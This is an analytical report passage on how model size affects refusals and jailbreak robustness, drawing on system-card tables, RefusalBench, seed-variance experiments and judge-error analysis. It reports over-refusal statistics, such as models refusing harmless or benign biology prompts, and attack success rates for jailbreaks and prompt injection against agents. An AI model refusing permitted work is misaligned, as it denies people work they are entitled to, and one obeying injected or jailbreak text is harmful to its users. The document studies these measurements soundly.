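Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its cards, Anthropic often tests several tiers of its Claude models on the same prompts. Haiku is the smallest and fastest tier, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and in 2026 Anthropic added a more capable tier called Mythos. Anthropic gives no parameter counts in its model descriptions, and neighbouring tiers can be close in ability. On Anthropic's own capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.9 and Opus 5.5 scores 169.1 (Anthropic, 2026).

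### Five Claude models on the same prompts

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic compared five models on harmful and harmless requests. The standard requests cover 15 topics in seven languages. Recent models make few errors on them, so Anthropic also generated a harder set in English. In that set, the harmful requests are less explicit, and the harmless ones come with elaborate justifications and academic framing.

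| Model | Harmful answers, standard (%) | False refusals, standard (%) | Harmful answers, harder (%) | False refusals, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.38 | 0.26 | 1.38 | 6.01 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.11 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 8.50 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The margins of error are at most 0.13 points, which implies tens of thousands of responses per model on the harder harmless prompts. Few outside studies use samples nearly that large.

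On the standard prompts, Opus gave fewer harmful answers than Sonnet in both versions, but more false refusals. If we count every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal, d′ is between 5.0 and 5.2 for all five models. They seem to differ in their refusal thresholds and hardly at all in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although with rates this close to zero, this result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption. Many of Opus 4.5's extra false refusals were in languages other than English. It refused 0.20% of the harmless requests in English and 1.47% in Hindi, compared with 0.06% and 0.24% for Haiku 4.5.

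On the harder prompts, however, Opus 4.5 made fewer errors of both kinds than Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so it was better there whatever the shape of the curves. But it was also the newest of the three. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, the latest Opus was still version 4.1.

Newer training could account for the whole advantage. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, false refusals on the harder prompts fell from 8.50% to 0.18%, and harmful answers also fell. Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds than the larger but older Opus 4.5. Anthropic explains that Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse harmless questions that came with elaborate justifications, whereas the 4.6 models are better at judging the underlying request. Neither of the two 4.6 models was better than the other on both measures.

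The amount of reasoning also affects these rates. Each rate in the table combines results with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Without it, Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.7% of the harder harmless prompts and Haiku 4.5 refused 7.2%. With it, they refused 5.3% and 4.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 4.5 points to 0.4. Reasoning also raised Haiku's rate of harmful answers on the harder set from 0.95% to 1.81%, which suggests that it worked partly like a higher refusal threshold for that model.

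Results from different cards cannot be combined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports that the model gave harmful answers to 0.62% of the standard harmful requests, less than half the rate in the later card. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests. The 2025 card's test of harmless requests was too easy to distinguish the models. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.02% of the requests and Opus 4.1 refused 0.08%, with margins of error as large as the differences.

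These tests use single messages, and two tiers that respond alike to a single message can behave differently in a conversation. Jordan asked models 60 questions that call for one negative opinion about an institution, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them and Haiku 4.5 answered 29.8%. Jordan then repeated the test, but preceded each question with a more extreme version, which the models usually declined. Opus 5 answered 65.8% of the original questions this time, and Haiku 4.5 answered 13.8%. Across nine models from three developers, whether the answer rate rose or fell did not track model size.

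The cards' single-message tests also do not measure resistance to jailbreaks designed to defeat a particular model. The order of the tiers may change under such attacks, as it did when Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano resisted requests written in verse better than the larger models in their families.

### Coding and computer-use agents

Agents, which write and run code or operate a computer, make more errors than chat models do in the standard tests, so differences between models are easier to see. For a test in the 2025 card, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 the tools of its coding product, Claude Code, and sent them 49 malicious requests, such as to write malware, and 61 legitimate ones, many about security.

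| Instructions | Malicious requests refused (%): Haiku, Sonnet | Legitimate requests helped (%): Haiku, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety instructions | 69.4, 66.9 | 88.9, 97.5 |
| First set of safety instructions | 96.3, 96.7 | 81.5, 92.8 |
| Revised set | 99.2, 95.5 | 87.7, 100.0 |

The first set of instructions raised refusals of malicious requests by 27 to 30 percentage points, about ten times the gap between the tiers without instructions. Sonnet helped with more legitimate requests in all three rows, and in the second row it also refused at least as many malicious ones. These results favour Sonnet, the larger tier, but with only 61 legitimate requests, each gap in help with them has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points.

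A year later the smallest tier had caught up. The next table gives results that Anthropic published in October 2026 for 61 harmful coding requests, each sent ten times, and 112 harmful tasks on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission. These tests measured the models without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Harmful coding requests refused (%) | Harmful computer tasks refused (%) |
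|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 58.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5 | 87.5 |

Mythos 5.1 refused the most in both tests, but refusals by the other three newer models did not follow tier order, and the samples are too small to separate most of them. The change from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is much larger than any difference between the newer tiers. Haiku also helped with a larger share of legitimate security requests, up from 88.7% to 98.9%, so a lower refusal threshold alone does not explain the change.

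A new version does not always reduce both kinds of error. In similar coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also made more false refusals.

The larger tier has a clearer advantage against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user has not asked for anything harmful. On a benchmark that allowed 15 attempts per attack, attackers succeeded in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 was vulnerable mainly when operating a computer through its screen, where the rate was 24.4%, compared with 0.2% in coding. The overall rate for Haiku 4.5 was 83.2%, so here too the change of version made a bigger difference than the change of tier.

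### Filters outside the model

Filters around a commercial model can block a request before or while the model answers. Anthropic chooses safeguards according to how dangerous a model's abilities could be, so larger tiers often have stricter ones. It released Haiku 4.5 under its AI Safety Level 2 standard, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under the stricter Level 3. In 2026 it gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, and these also limit some legitimate biology research. Users may therefore have more requests blocked with the larger model even if the model itself is no more likely to refuse.

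Filters can reverse which of two model tiers resists more attacks. In the 2025 card's test of prompt injection during computer use, Haiku 4.5 withstood 72.2% of attacks without a filter and Sonnet 4.5 withstood 78.0%. With filters on, Haiku withstood 92.4% and Sonnet 82.6%.

Jordan used providers' status codes to separate filter blocks from refusals the model wrote. The next table shows this breakdown for Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 on five public benchmarks. The first three contain harmless prompts and the last two contain harmful ones. Input filters blocked no Haiku prompts.

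| Benchmark | Opus 5, blocked by filter (%) | Opus 5, refused by model (%) | Opus 5, total (%) | Haiku 4.5, refused by model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4 | 6.2 | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| FalseReject | 13.0 | 15.7 | 28.7 | 45.2 |
| EvoRefuse | 10.1 | 2.2 | 12.3 | 11.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 16.3 | 80.8 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| HarmBench | 34.6 | 59.7 | 94.3 | 98.4 |

On EvoRefuse, Opus itself refused less than a fifth as many harmless prompts as Haiku, but with the filter's blocks included, Opus's total is slightly higher than Haiku's. On OR-Bench's hard subset, including the blocks narrows Opus's advantage from 27 points to 9.

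Leaving out the filter's blocks causes a different error on harmful prompts. On HarmBench, the filter stopped about a third of the prompts before Opus, the larger model, could refuse them in full. Without those blocks, Opus would look far more permissive than Haiku, with a refusal rate of 59.7% compared with 98.4%. Including them shrinks the gap from 39 points to 4.

Neither column gives the rate at which Opus 5 would refuse without a filter, but on OR-Bench's hard subset that rate lies between 6.2%, if the model would have answered everything the filter blocked, and 23.6%, if it would have refused all of it. Even the upper figure is below Haiku's 32.8%, so Opus would still make fewer false refusals on this benchmark. On EvoRefuse, the range is 2.2% to 12.3%, which just includes Haiku's rate.

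A user who sends borderline requests faces the combined refusal rate of the filter and the model, while a researcher studying how size affects refusal training needs the model's own rate. A developer's summary may not match either rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 places the model's false refusals among the lowest of any recent model, yet the filter and the model together refused almost a quarter of OR-Bench's hard subset. Anthropic's own harmless prompts are different and may be much easier.

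Opus 5 is also nine months newer than Haiku 4.5, so even comparing the models' own refusals does not separate the effect of size from that of release date. Jordan's other two pairs, from OpenAI and Google, have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts than GPT-5 mini (9.9% against 25.9%), but also fewer of HarmBench's harmful ones (71.2% against 94.2%). Google's larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused more of both than Gemini 3 Flash (19.3% against 7.0% of the harmless prompts, and 91.6% against 82.2% of the harmful ones).

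In both pairs, the difference looks more like a change in the threshold for refusing than a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the thresholds moved in opposite directions. Filters have less effect on these pairs. Of the study's 7,664 prompts, they blocked 146 sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, none sent to GPT-5 mini, and fewer than 50 sent to each Gemini model.

### Biology research prompts

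*RefusalBench* tests refusals in a field where developers are especially cautious. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the target. The benign version uses a human protein, and the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous pathogen, such as the one that causes tuberculosis. The dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Each model received every prompt five times, and three other models judged the responses. A separate set has 15 prompts that any model should refuse.

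The table shows three pairs from the *RefusalBench* leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the leaderboard's index, Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the 15 clearly dangerous prompts minus the rate on benign ones.

| Model | Benign refused (%) | Borderline refused (%) | Dual-use refused (%) | Clearly dangerous refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 3 | 45 |
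| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 17 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 16 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 52 | 88 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The Gemini pair is the best evidence that the larger tier has an advantage. Both models have the same version number, and Pro refused about twice as many of the clearly dangerous prompts as the smaller model, while refusing only 4% of the benign ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 15 dangerous prompts.

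Which of the two OpenAI models does better depends on which prompts count as harmful. On the leaderboard's index, GPT-5.5 scores 0.42 and GPT-5.4 Mini scores 0.06. If dual-use prompts replace the clearly dangerous ones, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts is 30 points for GPT-5.5 and 38 points for Mini, so the smaller model does better. Mini refused dual-use prompts four times as often as clearly dangerous ones, which suggests that something other than danger triggered its refusals.

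The two Claude models hardly differ. They may have learned the same policy, or the same filter may have made most of the decisions. *RefusalBench* favours the second kind of explanation, attributing the refusals more to Anthropic's service as a whole than to each model's weights. It notes that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models received the same reason code, for safety policy, but this is weak evidence because a model that refused on its own could receive the same code.

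A test with other system prompts gives better evidence that a shared filter made most of these refusals. Changing the wording moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other developers. Status codes like those Jordan used could show whether a filter was responsible. If it was, the match between Sonnet and Opus is not evidence about the effect of size.

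A change of version could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. The false refusal rates of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by one percentage point, but comparing Opus 4.7 with Sonnet 4.6 would suggest that the larger tier makes more than twice as many false refusals.

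## How much of a size difference could be chance or measurement error

Nearly every comparison so far uses one trained model of each size. If the larger model has the lower attack success rate (ASR), the cause may be its size, but it may also be prompts that happened to suit it, a lucky training run, or a judge that made more mistakes on the smaller model. Some of these effects are large enough to produce the differences that studies attribute to size.

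### Sampling error with 400 prompts

Any test set is a sample of the requests that people could send. If two models have ASRs p₁ and p₂ on n prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. In Pal's survey, jailbreak templates had an ASR of 65.6% on Llama 3.2 1B and 53.8% on the 3B, with 400 prompts per model. The standard error is √(0.656 × 0.344/400 + 0.538 × 0.462/400), or about 3.4 points. The measured gap of 11.8 points therefore has an interval from about 5 to 19 points. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it could account for half of it.

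The formula treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although both models received the same prompts. A prompt that is hard to refuse tends to raise both rates, so some of the chance variation cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 67 prompts worked only on the 1B model, 20 worked only on the 3B, and the rest had the same result on both. Comparing the models prompt by prompt then narrows the interval to about 7 to 16 points. The true uncertainty can also be larger than the formula gives, because many test sets combine a limited number of requests with a limited number of templates, and prompts that share a template tend to succeed or fail together.

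If a study tests too few models, an apparent effect of size could be due to chance, even with many prompts per model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* sent 250 prompts to each of seven models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to have lower attack success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but the p-value was 0.12. This means that if size had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 12% of the time.

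Seven models are too few to support the paper's conclusion that size does not predict robustness. The correlation was −0.64, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.9 to +0.2, so the data are compatible with a strong benefit of size or with none. Only a correlation stronger than about 0.79 would have passed the usual 5% threshold. The models also came from five developers, so even a clear trend could have reflected differences in company policy rather than size.

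### Training the same model again

Chang and colleagues measured how much two models can differ by chance alone. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a text collection filtered and mixed in a particular way. For each recipe, DataDecide includes three one-billion-parameter models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. The researchers gave each of these 75 models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the seed that orders the examples, which produced 150 models.

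They sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each. For each prompt, they recorded the share of coherent responses that the judge did not label as refusals. They then correlated these rates across prompts between pairs of models, and corrected the correlations for the noise of having only 20 responses per prompt.

Jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.984 between two post-trained copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. Even with the same seed, one pretraining run and two repeats of it produced models with an average correlation of only 0.844, because small unpredictable differences in the GPUs' calculations build up during training.

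Differences between training runs affect studies that develop attacks on one model and reuse them on others. Prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one model worked that often on a second model post-trained from the same pretraining run in 75.0% of cases, and on a model from another pretraining run in 60.9%. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and in 27% of pairs that shared only their training data. *JailBound* reused prompts developed on a single Qwen2.5 14B model. Another training run of that model might have produced different prompts, and perhaps a different ranking of the model sizes tested with them.

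How often a model fails depends more on the data. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the recipe's interval runs from 12% to 70%) and depend on the judge. With a second judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. Under either judge, the pretraining run and the seed, which both reflect chance in training, together account for at least half of the variance.

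The next table gives the standard deviation that each source of variation adds to a model's average rate, in percentage points.

| Source of variation | Jailbreaks not refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 1.9 |

For jailbreaks, the two sources of chance variation in training combine to √(2.7² + 2.1²), or about 3.4 points. A single model typically differs from the average for its recipe by this much. The error from sampling responses was only 0.15 points, so collecting more responses would have made almost no difference.

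False refusals vary even more, by about 4.5 points for a single model, and the pretraining run alone accounts for 72% of their variance. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues post-trained each of the three pretrained models four times. The three models' false refusal rates, averaged over those four versions, were about 40%, 28% and 32%. All twelve versions had the same size, data and safety training, yet their rates ranged from 26% to 43%.

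### Average rates at three sizes

Chang and colleagues also post-trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters using the same recipe. Each row of the table covers twelve models, from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each.

| Size | Jailbreaks not refused, average (%) | Range over the twelve models (%) | Prompts refused in every response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 78.4 | 74.6–80.5 | 0.0 |
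| 300M | 70.3 | 63.5–77.5 | 0.7 |
| 1B | 49.1 | 46.2–51.9 | 11.6 |

The fall from 150M to 1B is far too large to come from chance differences between training runs. The averages also show a smaller fall from 150M to 300M, but the ranges for those two sizes overlap, so a researcher who tested only one model of each size could have found that the 150M model refused more jailbreaks than the 300M model.

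The cause of the fall is less certain. The smaller models had less pretraining as well as fewer parameters. Chang and colleagues' computing budgets imply that the 150M models saw about an eighth as much text as the 1B models. The comparison by size gives average rates only for jailbreaks, so the small models may have refused all kinds of prompts less often. Those rates count any coherent response that is not a refusal, which could include harmless replies from a model that misunderstood the prompt.

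Changing the safety data had about as large an effect as these changes in size. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples used to fine-tune the 1B models with an equal number from other public datasets, the average share of jailbreaks that the models did not refuse fell from 49% to 25%. That 24-point drop is slightly larger than the 21-point drop between 300M and 1B.

### One 8B model against one 70B model

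Chang and colleagues trained no models above one billion parameters, so the spread among larger models is unknown. If it were the same, the difference between two single models on jailbreaks would have a standard error of 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points, and a 95% margin of about 10 points in either direction. The margin for false refusals would be about 12 or 13 points. Using more test prompts would not reduce either margin.

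These margins would change how to read several earlier results. The 11.8-point gap between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B has an interval of about 5 to 19 points if we count only uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Adding chance variation in training widens it to between about zero and 23 points. With both sources included, the 38.6-point gap between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B in the same survey would still be well above zero, at roughly 27 to 50 points. The HarmBench averages for standard requests changed by no more than 8 points between 7B and 13B in any family, so chance variation in training could have produced those changes or hidden real differences.

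On OR-Bench's hard subset, Llama 3.1 70B's false refusal rate was 28 points below the 8B's, well outside the margin. Qwen 1.5 32B's rate was 11.5 points above the 7B's, just inside the margin. The 32B model also had more false refusals on a second benchmark, but both results come from the same two trained models. If either model had an unusual training run, the effect would show up on every benchmark.

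Results from several families are more informative than a result from one because chance affects each family independently. If size had no effect, five families would all show a change in the same direction only one time in 16.

These margins are only a rough guide. Rates close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary, and commercial post-training, which uses more data and more stages, might make runs differ less or more. The judge's errors also inflated the spread. After Chang and colleagues corrected for them, the average non-refusal rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8%, and the same correction would roughly halve the margin for jailbreaks.

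### Judge errors that vary with size

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that for a comparison of ASRs to be meaningful, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another, which would be unfair at any sample size. Comparisons within a model family usually meet this condition. The second is harder to meet because the judge may be more accurate on some models than on others.

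The rate that a judge reports depends on two properties:

reported ASR = T × true ASR + F × (1 − true ASR)

Here T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as successes. Chang and colleagues estimated both by labelling 400 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The models complied with 29.7% of the jailbreaks by their labels and 54.9% by the judge's. T was 98% and F was about 37%.

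If T and F are the same for both models, the judge's errors only shrink the measured difference between them. With these values, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 12. If F differs between the models, their reported rates can differ even when their true rates are equal. Suppose both models truly comply with 30% of the prompts, and the judge wrongly counts 37% of the small model's other responses as compliant but only 10% of the large model's. The reported rates would be 55% and 36%.

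Small models give judges more chances to make this kind of mistake. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* found that small models sometimes gave replies unrelated to the prompt, which noticeably inflated their ASR under fixed judging rules, so the researchers switched to a language model as the judge. In Pal's survey, the judge agreed least with a human on the small models that had the highest ASRs.

The seven-model study shows that a trivial scoring mistake can create a large apparent difference between models. Its rule-based judge, which looked for refusal phrases, put the ASR at 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A language-model judge put the rates at 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge's phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. That mistake accounts for at least 49 of the 102 successes it recorded for Llama 3.1 8B and 31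 of the 99 for Llama 3.2 3B. The study had not yet validated the language-model judge against human labels either.

Judge errors matter more when an attack allows many tries. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, if a judge wrongly reports success with probability f on each response, the chance of at least one false success in K tries is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With 25 tries, a 1% error rate produces a false success on 22% of requests, and a 3% error rate on 53%. A judge that is only slightly less accurate on a small model could therefore make that model look far less safe under these attacks.

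### Verdicts that change from run to run

A language model acting as judge may label the same response harmful one time and safe the next. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm measured this inconsistency using four attack methods on five open models, including Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. As judges, they used the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

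The usual practice is to ask the judge for one verdict per response. When the researchers instead counted a success only if ten verdicts in a row were harmful, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in every combination of attack, model and judge. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the drop, so it came from randomness in the verdicts and not from the responses. A judge at temperature zero can still be wrong, but it gives the same wrong verdict each time it judges the same response.

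The larger judge gave lower attack success rates than the smaller one, and the gap grew with the size of the target model, reaching 20 points for the 70B model. A study that used the larger judge could therefore find a greater benefit of size than one that used the smaller judge on the same models. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper's main text describes an evaluation set of 10 prompts, while its appendix gives 1,000. If 10 is correct, with five repetitions of each attack, each rate rests on only about 50 attack runs.

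### What still differs within a released family

Even with perfect measurements, two models in a family may differ in more than size. The table lists documented examples and how each could affect a comparison.

| Difference | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Small Qwen3 models learned from larger ones, and small Llama 2 chat models from the 70B's answers | Makes sizes look more alike |
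| Amount of pretraining text | The 150M models that Chang and colleagues used saw about an eighth as much text as the 1B models | Adds the effect of more text to the effect of size |
| Safety data | Meta used different proportions for different sizes of Llama 3.1 | Changes how readily each size refuses |
| Compression | Pal compressed the weights of only the smaller models | May alter refusals in those models alone |
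| Decoding settings | Pal ran small Qwen2.5 models at temperature 0.7 and larger ones at the hosting service's default | May raise or lower either rate |
| Version | Monteuuis and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Adds changes in training between versions |

Decoding settings can also affect one size more than another. When Monteuuis and colleagues raised the target model's temperature during the attack search, the attack success rate rose by up to 18 points for the 70B model but did not change consistently for the 1B and 8B models.

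A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In one test, two Claude models each answered 20 harmless prompts ten times at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for the larger Sonnet 4.6. Commercial products may also have filters that block different requests for different tiers.

### A comparison that would isolate size

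In a better experiment, researchers would pretrain models of several sizes on the same text, without distillation, and repeat each run with different seeds. They would then post-train every copy on several mixes of safety and helpfulness data, because the mix that suits a small model may not suit a large one. They would test all versions with the same numerical precision and decoding settings, on harmless prompts, direct harmful requests, fixed jailbreaks and attacks developed separately for each model. The results would show the trade-off between robustness and false refusals at each size, and how much it varies between training runs.

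People would also need to label a random sample of responses from each model size without knowing which model wrote them. The samples would have to be fairly large. In one audit, Chang and colleagues labelled about 80 responses per model, but only 20 to 24 of these could be used to estimate the judge's errors on jailbreaks, which was too few for a reliable estimate for any single model.

The main obstacle to repeating the full training process is the GPU time needed for pretraining. One 1B pretraining run took Chang and colleagues about 745 GPU hours, compared with about 30 for post-training. They cite an earlier project in which each 7B pretraining run took about 15,000 hours on an older GPU. Repeating only post-training helps little. Four post-training runs from one pretrained model reduce the standard error for jailbreaks from 3.4 to 2.9 points, while two pretraining runs with one post-training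 run each reduce it to 2.4, and three to 2.0.

If pretraining runs at larger sizes varied about as much as those at 1B, then with three runs at each of two sizes, the difference between the sizes would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points for jailbreak refusals and about 7 points for false refusals.
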